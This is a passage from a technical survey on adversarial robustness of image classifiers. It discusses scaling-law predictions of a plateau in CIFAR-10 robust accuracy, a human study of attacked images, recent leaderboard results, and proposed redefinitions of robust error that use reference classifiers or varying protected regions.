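The last row is the plateau near 90% that the paper reports. Progress towards it would be very slow, because halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images, and halving both the data term and the model term takes about 370 times as much computation. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. By their formula, the best use of that budget would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion perfect images, which would give 88.7% accuracy.

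At a more ordinary scale, the fits indicated that the networks holding earlier records were too large for the amount of data they had seen. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, using the same computation with which a network of 267 million parameters had reached 70.69%. With a larger budget, a network of 366 million parameters reached 73.71%, compared with 71.07% for the previous best. This run processed 500 million generated images, counting repeats, and some real ones, and took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations. The budget of $10^{30}$ operations is about 700 million times larger.

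### How firmly the data support a plateau

The plateau lies well outside the measured range. The starting point in the table has a predicted loss of 0.73, and the plateau corresponds to 0.48. The straight line that converts loss to accuracy also has to hold between those two values.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried three ways of fitting their results and regard the conclusions as similar. The three fits give roughly the same division of computation between a larger network and more images, but they differ on the limit. A more elaborate formula, in which poor images cause earlier overfitting, gives $E=0.52$ for perfect images and therefore a plateau near 87%. The simplest fit is a pure power law in the amount of computation, with no constant term and therefore no plateau. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations. Under the formula in the last subsection,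 no amount of computation could bring the loss below 0.56 with those images.

A small change in the shape of the curve can change the accuracy at which it levels off. If the data term were $4.39/D^{0.16}$ instead of $9.89/D^{0.23}$, and the constant were lower by 0.088, the new curve would stay within 0.004 of the old one between 5 million and 100 million images, a difference of less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. But it would level off at 96% instead of 90%. A single accuracy measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.45 points. Comparing networks on the same images is more precise, and the researchers had dozens of runs, but the two curves would still be hard to tell apart.

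In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran into similar trouble with language models. They found that extrapolating a loss compounds small errors, and that carefully tuning training settings such as the learning rate matters more than any other step. Their estimate of the scaling law was unreliable with 16 configurations per model size and became accurate only with 256. Bartoldson and colleagues did tune the learning rate and batch size to the amount of data, but in a preliminary study.

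### What the irreducible loss measures

Even if the value of $E$ were exactly right, it would be a limit for the method that produced the losses, not necessarily for every classifier. Scaling-law researchers interpret the constant in both ways. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats it as the Bayes-optimal loss, fixed by the data distribution and the training objective. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it as the lowest loss that a given kind of model can reach on one dataset after unlimited training on another.

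The CIFAR-10 results support the second reading better. All the networks were tested on the same images, yet the fitted constant was 0.56 for the best generator and 0.48 for perfect images, so it depends on the source of the training data as well as on the test distribution. The value of 0.48 comes from extrapolating to an FID of zero, which no generator has reached. Even an FID of zero would not guarantee perfect images, because FID compares only the means and covariances of features extracted by a network. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help, and note that these images are easier to classify than real ones.

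Any flaw that all the runs share also contributes to $E$. On the symmetric synthetic faces, Richardson and Weiss's networks stayed fragile after a million new images, although the optimal classifier was robust. If that fragility persisted with more images and larger networks, a scaling law fitted to their losses would have an irreducible term that comes entirely from the learner. Bartoldson and colleagues used one family of networks and one training objective, so their fit cannot separate the learner's contribution to $E$ from the distribution's.

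The loss is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. TRADES adds the ordinary loss on unaltered images to five times a measure of how much the prediction changes under attack. For well-separated classes with 5% of their labels flipped at random, the lowest possible TRADES loss is about 0.20, even though such classes have no population trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Attacked images that people misclassify

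Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence that the plateau is real. They suspected that some attacks change an image so much that its label no longer fits, in which case no sensible classifier could give the expected answer. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. They then labelled the originals, and marked each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

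On average, the three people were right about 64% of the attacked images. The researchers assumed that people would also be right about all 7,371 images on which the network had withstood the attack, which gives an overall human accuracy of

$$\frac{7{,}371+0.637\times2{,}629}{10{,}000}\approx90.5\%.$$

GPT-4 was right about 44% of the 2,629 images, or 85.3% overall on the same assumption.

Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the researchers called an attacked image valid only if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. The paper also says that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label, but that figure is the average human error of 9.5%, which is a looser measure. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class,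 as with an attacked horse that looked like a different animal. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and estimated human accuracy is 96.5%.

The human estimate of 90.5% is close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%, but either number could easily be off by several points, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. People were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. They misclassified about 11% of the originals if that difference is in percentage points, or 15% if it is relative. The attack did not cause those errors, but counting them lowers the estimate by 3 or 4 points. The estimate also assumes that people classify the other 7,371 images perfectly, which makes it too high. If they missed 2% of those, it would fall by 1.5 points.

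The attack also targeted the network, not the people. An attacker who could optimise against human vision might cause people to misclassify many more images. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their numbers do not represent how people would perform under direct attack. The 90% is therefore not human robust accuracy in the sense of Acc$_\varepsilon$, which could be much lower.

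An attack that makes a horse look like a dog lowers robust accuracy, but it forces a trade-off with accuracy on unaltered images only if some horse and dog images lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Suppose there are only two images, one horse and one dog, and they are equally common. If they are between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy. A classifier that answers "horse" everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the horse image, and "dog" elsewhere, reaches 50% and still labels both unaltered images correctly. If the images are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the attacker can turn each into the other. A classifier that labels both correctly then has zero robust accuracy, while one that always answers "horse" has 50%.

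The invalid images would therefore point to a trade-off if they could also occur as ordinary photographs of the wrong class. Nobody tested whether they can. Yang and colleagues found no pairs of CIFAR-10 training images this close together with different labels, but a sample of that size could easily miss them. An attacked image of a horse may instead fool people but never occur without an attack. In that case, a classifier could label it "horse" without losing any standard accuracy.

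### Human vision as evidence for a robust classifier

Bubeck and colleagues argue that human vision shows that a robust classifier is possible, and the human study on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 supports them in part. People could still recognise many of the attacked images that the best network misclassified, so a classifier could do better than that network. But people also failed on enough images that human performance gives no reason to expect robust accuracy close to 100%.

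The study also supports Tsipras and colleagues' reply that people can be less accurate than trained models. People's errors on the unaltered originals alone amount to 3 or 4% of the test set, while Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy of networks at about 100%. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which handicaps people, and the participants had no special training. Still, people were fairly robust and somewhat less accurate than the best network, as one would expect if robustness trades off against accuracy.

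People do better with larger photographs. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, and six participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength. But the patterns were the same kind for everyone and were not optimised to fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which small $\ell_2$ perturbations did mislead people about high-resolution photographs, more easily when the perturbations came from attacking a robust network. Human robustness therefore depends on the attack, as it does for networks, and there is no known way to find the worst attack on a person.

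### Robust and standard accuracy since 2024

In an April 2026 copy of the public leaderboard RobustBench, the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still in first place for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a modification of that network, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) also names the 2024 network as the state of the art.

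*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result that the leaderboard copy does not list. Using 50 million generated images, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, reached 95.76% standard and 74.97% robust accuracy. The table shows this result beside others listed by Huang and colleagues and RobustBench, all for AutoAttack at 8/255.

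| Network | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Transformer ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Transformer ViT-L/2, long training | 50 million | 95.8% | 75.0% |

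Among the WideResNets, standard and robust accuracy both rise with the number of images, though the larger datasets were mostly used with larger networks and longer training. The transformers show that the amount of data isn't the only limit on accuracy. With the same 50 million images, ViT-B/2 had higher standard and robust accuracy than WideResNet-70-16, with about a third as many parameters. Training ViT-L/2 five times as long on those images raised its standard accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% and its robust accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0%. The robust accuracies are all far below 90%, so they don't contradict the predicted plateau, but they show that a curve fitted only to WideResNets need not hold for other networks.

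Wu and colleagues also varied the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. Raising it from 2 to 6 did not make a ViT-B/2 more robust. Robust accuracy went from 71.2% to 70.7%, and standard accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Bartoldson and colleagues used a weight of 5, which an earlier study had found best for WideResNets, so the best setting depends on the network.

Other changes to training also recover standard accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to match the internal features of a diffusion model. For a network trained without generated images, this raised standard accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. The diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10, so the improvement required no new photographs. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, used much smaller perturbations for training images close to the decision boundary. Standard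 accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. Both results suggest that adversarial training gives up some accuracy unnecessarily.

The broadest recent study of data size used attacks that had no size limit and did not adapt to the classifier, so it provides little evidence about the worst perturbation within 8/255. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, testing them with masks, corruptions, style changes and similar alterations. Ten times as much data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one about 13 points lower. Across the whole range of data sizes, their fitted line falls from about 36% to 23%. Larger datasets tended to be used with larger networks, so data may account for less of this fall than the line suggests.

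If the best possible standard accuracy is about 100%, the RobustBench leader is about 6.3 points below it and the transformer of Wu and colleagues is about 4.2 points below. The transformer's standard accuracy is a point higher than that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for comparison, which has 94.8% standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. But that network is smaller and was trained without generated images. A fairer test would train the same transformer on the same 50 million images without adversarial training.

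A robust accuracy of 75% therefore requires giving up at most about 4 points of standard accuracy, with the same provisos as for Raghunathan and colleagues' network, where the limit was 8.2 points. But a population trade-off concerns the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach. If that is close to 90%, going from 75% to 90% might require giving up more standard accuracy than reaching 75% does, and no existing network is robust enough to show whether this is so.

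## Proposals to count only perturbations that keep the true label

Robust error is usually defined as in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES. Under this definition, a classifier must keep giving the original label throughout the perturbation ball, even where another label has become more probable. Several researchers consider this a flaw and argue that correcting it removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

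### How a fixed label penalises the optimal rule

Suppose that $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and that the label is $+1$ with probability $x$. The Bayes-optimal rule answers $+1$ above ½ and has a standard error of 25%. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the threshold, which raises the robust error to

$$2\varepsilon+\big(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\big)^2=36\%.$$

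An input that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 counts as an error even though $+1$ is the best possible answer at 0.55. No other threshold does better at this budget, so the penalty gives no reason to change the rule. At a budget of 0.25, the optimal rule has a robust error of 56%, while a rule that always answers $+1$ has 50%. With the label fixed, the constant rule therefore scores better, even though it is wrong on about half of all unaltered inputs.

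*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) bounds how much standard accuracy a robust-optimal rule can lose relative to the Bayes-optimal rule. Let $\Phi(\varepsilon)$ be the share of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal boundary. The Bayes-optimal rule's robust error exceeds its standard error by at most $\Phi(\varepsilon)$. A robust-optimal rule's robust error is no higher than the Bayes-optimal rule's, and its standard error is no higher than its own robust error, so it loses at most $\Phi(\varepsilon)$ of standard accuracy. In the example, at a budget of 0.25, the bound is 50 points and the actual loss is 25. The same bound would apply to photographs, but calculating it requires knowing the optimal boundary.

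### Errors relative to a reference classifier

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) uses a reference classifier $g$ to decide which perturbations count. For photographs, $g$ might be a person. A perturbation within the budget counts against $f$ only if $f$ agrees with $g$ on the original input, and the perturbation changes $f$'s label but not $g$'s. The adversarial risk $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$ is the share of inputs with such a perturbation. In the uniform example, the rule with its threshold at ½ has zero adversarial risk when it is also the reference classifier, because every perturbation that changes its label also changes the reference label.

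With $R(f)$ for the standard error, the learner minimises

$$R(f)+\lambda R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f),\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

Suggala and colleagues prove that if $g$ is Bayes-optimal and the learner may choose any classifier, every minimiser is Bayes-optimal, whatever the value of $\lambda$. $g$ minimises both terms, since it has the lowest possible standard error and its adversarial risk is zero because only perturbations that do not change its own label count. Any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal has a higher standard error, which its adversarial risk cannot offset because that risk is never negative. They also prove a version for the logistic loss, provided that the probability of $+1$ differs from ½ by at least some fixed amount.

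The usual definition gives the same result if the optimal rule keeps its label within $\varepsilon$ of almost every input. Otherwise, some other classifier is preferable when $\lambda$ is large enough. In the uniform example with a budget of 0.1, always predicting $+1$ is preferable once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.3. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 violates the constant-label condition for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.1, about three times the usual size. They leave open whether the condition holds at the usual size.

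The new definition still allows many adversarial examples. Suppose a few useful features give the optimal rule an accuracy of 99.87%, and another 10,000 features are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. With the weights scaled so that the optimal score has mean $9y$ and standard deviation 3, a classifier that also gives each noise feature a weight of 0.01 is still 99.8% accurate. Shifting every noise feature by 0.18 toward the wrong class lowers its accuracy to 0.2%. The reference ignores the noise features, so the shift doesn't change its label and all these errors count. More data would help here because a learner could estimate the noise features' weights more precisely and bring them closer to zero.

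If the extra features are always zero in the data, more data does not help, because the weights on those features do not affect standard accuracy. Suggala and colleagues show that gradient descent leaves these weights at their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. The resulting classifier is Bayes-optimal but fragile, like the one with the tilted boundary on the line segment. So a classifier can be Bayes-optimal without minimising the joint objective, even though every minimiser is Bayes-optimal.

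### Protected regions that vary from point to point

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri keep the original label but change the region over which a classifier has to give it. Their neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier is the nearest-point rule from the first section. For an input $x$ whose most probable label is $+1$, the protected region is

$$V_x=\{x':\ \mathrm{dist}(x',x)<\mathrm{dist}(x',M)\},$$

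where $M$ contains all inputs that can occur and for which $+1$ is not the more probable label. The rule gives the same answer throughout this region, so it keeps its full accuracy however an attacker moves inputs within their regions.

In the uniform example, the region around 0.9 extends down to 0.7, while the region around 0.52 extends only to 0.51. Accuracy over these regions is the full 75%, compared with 64% for a fixed budget of 0.1. The regions are smaller than necessary, because the optimal rule assigns the same label down to 0.5. The theorem that no equally accurate classifier can do strictly better everywhere therefore needs an exception for classes that touch.

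Chowdhury and Urner propose a similar criterion, that a classifier should give a constant label on the largest ball around $x$ on which the nearest-point rule does. They point out that a fixed radius can also be too small. Suppose two inputs on the left lie at heights 0.9 and 1.1 and two on the right at heights 0.9 and 2, with the lower one of each pair in one class and the upper one in the other. A flat boundary at height 1 withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.1, the most that the left pair allows. A boundary that rises to 1.45 on the right would protect the right pair against much larger perturbations, but with a fixed radius of 0.1 it scores no better than the flat one. If the radius is instead slightly too large, a robust-optimal rule can disagree with the Bayes-optimal one on half of all inputs. Their conclusion is the title of a later version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds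 with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022).

These criteria remove the trade-off by requiring little robustness near the decision boundary, where robustness conflicts with accuracy. In the uniform example, the protected region around an input at 0.501 reaches only to 0.5005. An attacker with a known $\varepsilon$ can perturb inputs near the boundary as much as any others, so full accuracy over these regions gives no assurance against that attacker.

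### Probabilities instead of labels

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, apply the argument to the loss used in training. Adversarial training pushes the model's label probabilities at $x'$ towards the true probabilities at $x$, so it penalises even a model whose probabilities are all exactly correct. In the uniform example, $+1$ has a probability of 80% at $x=0.8$ and 90% at $x'=0.9$. The most probable label is the same at both points, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their label probabilities, which this loss uses to measure mismatch, is about 0.044.

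Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's probabilities at $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)\Big].$$

The true probabilities $p$ now give a loss of zero, so the minimum is both accurate and robust in this sense. Minimising SCORE directly would require knowing how the true probabilities change with $x$, so Pang and colleagues replace KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. With this distance, SCORE differs from the usual robust loss by at most a constant $C$, which is the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball, averaged over inputs. A learner can therefore reduce SCORE by reducing the usual loss, but only up to a point. In a one-dimensional simulation, SCORE began to rise again once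 the usual loss fell below $C$, because the model had become smoother than the true probabilities.

This led them to use squared error instead of KL divergence in TRADES. For a small CIFAR-10 network, standard accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.5% and robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.4%. For a larger network trained with a million generated images, standard accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.0%, while robust accuracy fell from 63.6% to 63.4%. Robust accuracy is measured in the usual way here, so the gain in standard accuracy comes from better training, not a more lenient test.

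Pang and colleagues leave the test unchanged because they assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the ball. If so, the Bayes-optimal classifier is already robust by the usual definition, and there is no population trade-off to remove. They explain why a particular loss can reduce accuracy, but they assume that the distribution itself does not force a trade-off. They also acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

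### Changes that a classifier should notice

When a perturbation changes the true label, one can ignore it, as Suggala and colleagues do, or require the classifier to change its answer too. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, argue for the second option, which counts an altered input as an error if the classifier gets that input's own true label wrong. By this definition, a classifier that makes no errors anywhere has no adversarial examples, but one that makes a few errors can still have many. For uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, they prove that an attacker can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50% by changing about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits, which is 117 bits when $n$ is 10,000. By the same calculation, if more data reduced the initial error to one in a million, changing about 240 of the 10,000 bits would still raise it to 50%. Diochnos and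 colleagues acknowledge that real images are not uniformly random.

A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that alters the true label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced this idea, and Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training for robustness to norm-bounded perturbations makes this failure worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4 to make them look like other digits, then asked 40 people to label the results. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 of 100 automatically altered images and for 44 of 50 that a researcher had altered by hand.

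They then tested a network with a mathematical proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at this budget. It gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered images, but it agreed with people on only 63% of those and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees accuracy only against the original labels. Only 21 images altered within a budget of 0.3 got a new label from people. An ordinary network matched the new label on 33% of them, and an adversarially trained one matched it on none.

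A smaller budget doesn't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, and another changed by invisible random noise of the same $\ell_2$ size. Any fixed $\ell_2$ budget allows both changes or neither. A better distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They point out that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label each image by its nearest labelled example.

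### Choosing the reference

Every classifier has zero adversarial risk when it is its own reference, so these definitions depend heavily on the choice of reference. The theorem requires a Bayes-optimal reference, which nobody has for photographs. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) similarly objects to comparing predictions with the true label of the altered input, since altered inputs usually have no labels. Suggala and colleagues suggest using a network trained on more data as the reference instead. But if that network is fragile, any perturbation that fools it will not count against the classifier being tested.

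People could also serve as the reference, but they may not be Bayes-optimal. Suppose the reference in the uniform example switches to $+1$ at 0.6 instead of 0.5. With $\lambda=1$ and a budget of 0.1, the Bayes-optimal rule has a joint loss of 35% (25% standard error plus 10% adversarial risk). The reference has a joint loss of 26%, all of it standard error. A learner that minimizes joint loss therefore matches the reference and loses one percentage point of standard accuracy. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off returns when the reference is not Bayes-optimal.

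Bayes optimality does not determine the reference where no data occur, and the nearest-point rule may not match human judgement there. An average MNIST training image is 0.99 away in $\ell_\infty$ distance from the nearest image of another class. After a change of 0.4, the image is still closer to the original than to that other image, so a nearest-point rule built from the training images would usually keep the label, but people would disagree with that label on most of the handmade images.

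Chowdhury and Urner instead estimate the protected region from data, as a ball around each training input with a radius of up to half the distance to the nearest input with a different label. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on inputs sampled from these balls still approaches perfect standard accuracy when labels are noise-free. With noisy labels, the balls can be far too small. In the uniform example with 10,000 training inputs, an input near 0.9 typically has an oppositely labelled neighbour within about 0.001, although the optimal rule gives the same answer within a radius of 0.4. On the Tsipras distribution, the balls would be far too large. In the earlier hypothetical sample of 50,000, half the smallest distance between inputs of different classes is 2.2, but a perturbation of about 0.035 is enough to change the optimal rule's answer on a typical input.

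### The Tsipras distribution under the new criterion

In the earlier Tsipras example, an attack with a budget of $2\eta$ lowers the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal rule from 99.95% to 0.6% but leaves the rule that uses only the first feature at 95%. If the Bayes-optimal rule is the reference, both rules have zero adversarial risk, because the Bayes-optimal rule changes its answer only when the reference does and the first-feature rule never changes its answer. The Bayes-optimal rule therefore scores better on the joint objective for every $\lambda$. The trade-off no longer appears in the criterion, but an attacker can still make the Bayes-optimal rule wrong almost every time.

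The reference gives the most probable label on the assumption that nobody has altered the input. This weakens one defense of the result, that the optimal rule is right to change its answer because the attacked input now looks like an ordinary member of the other class. Suppose the first feature indicates $+1$ and the weak features indicate $-1$. Without an attacker, $-1$ is usually the better answer. If an attacker has reversed the weak features of every input, $+1$ is almost certainly correct. Unlike the new criterion, robust accuracy measures how well a classifier recovers the original label when it can't tell whether the input was attacked.

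The new criterion resolves the problem if the label describes the altered input. A 3 redrawn as a 5 is a 5, and a classifier should classify it as one. But if the label describes something the perturbation doesn't change, the criterion hides the problem. A malicious program disguised to resemble harmless ones is still malicious, even if nearly all undisguised programs with the same features are harmless. The Tsipras construction is the second kind of case, because it draws the label first and the attack changes only the features.

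In the human study on CIFAR-10, people still recognised the original class in most of the attacked images, but not in all of them. If human judgement defined the true label, the network's errors would count only on the images that people still recognised.
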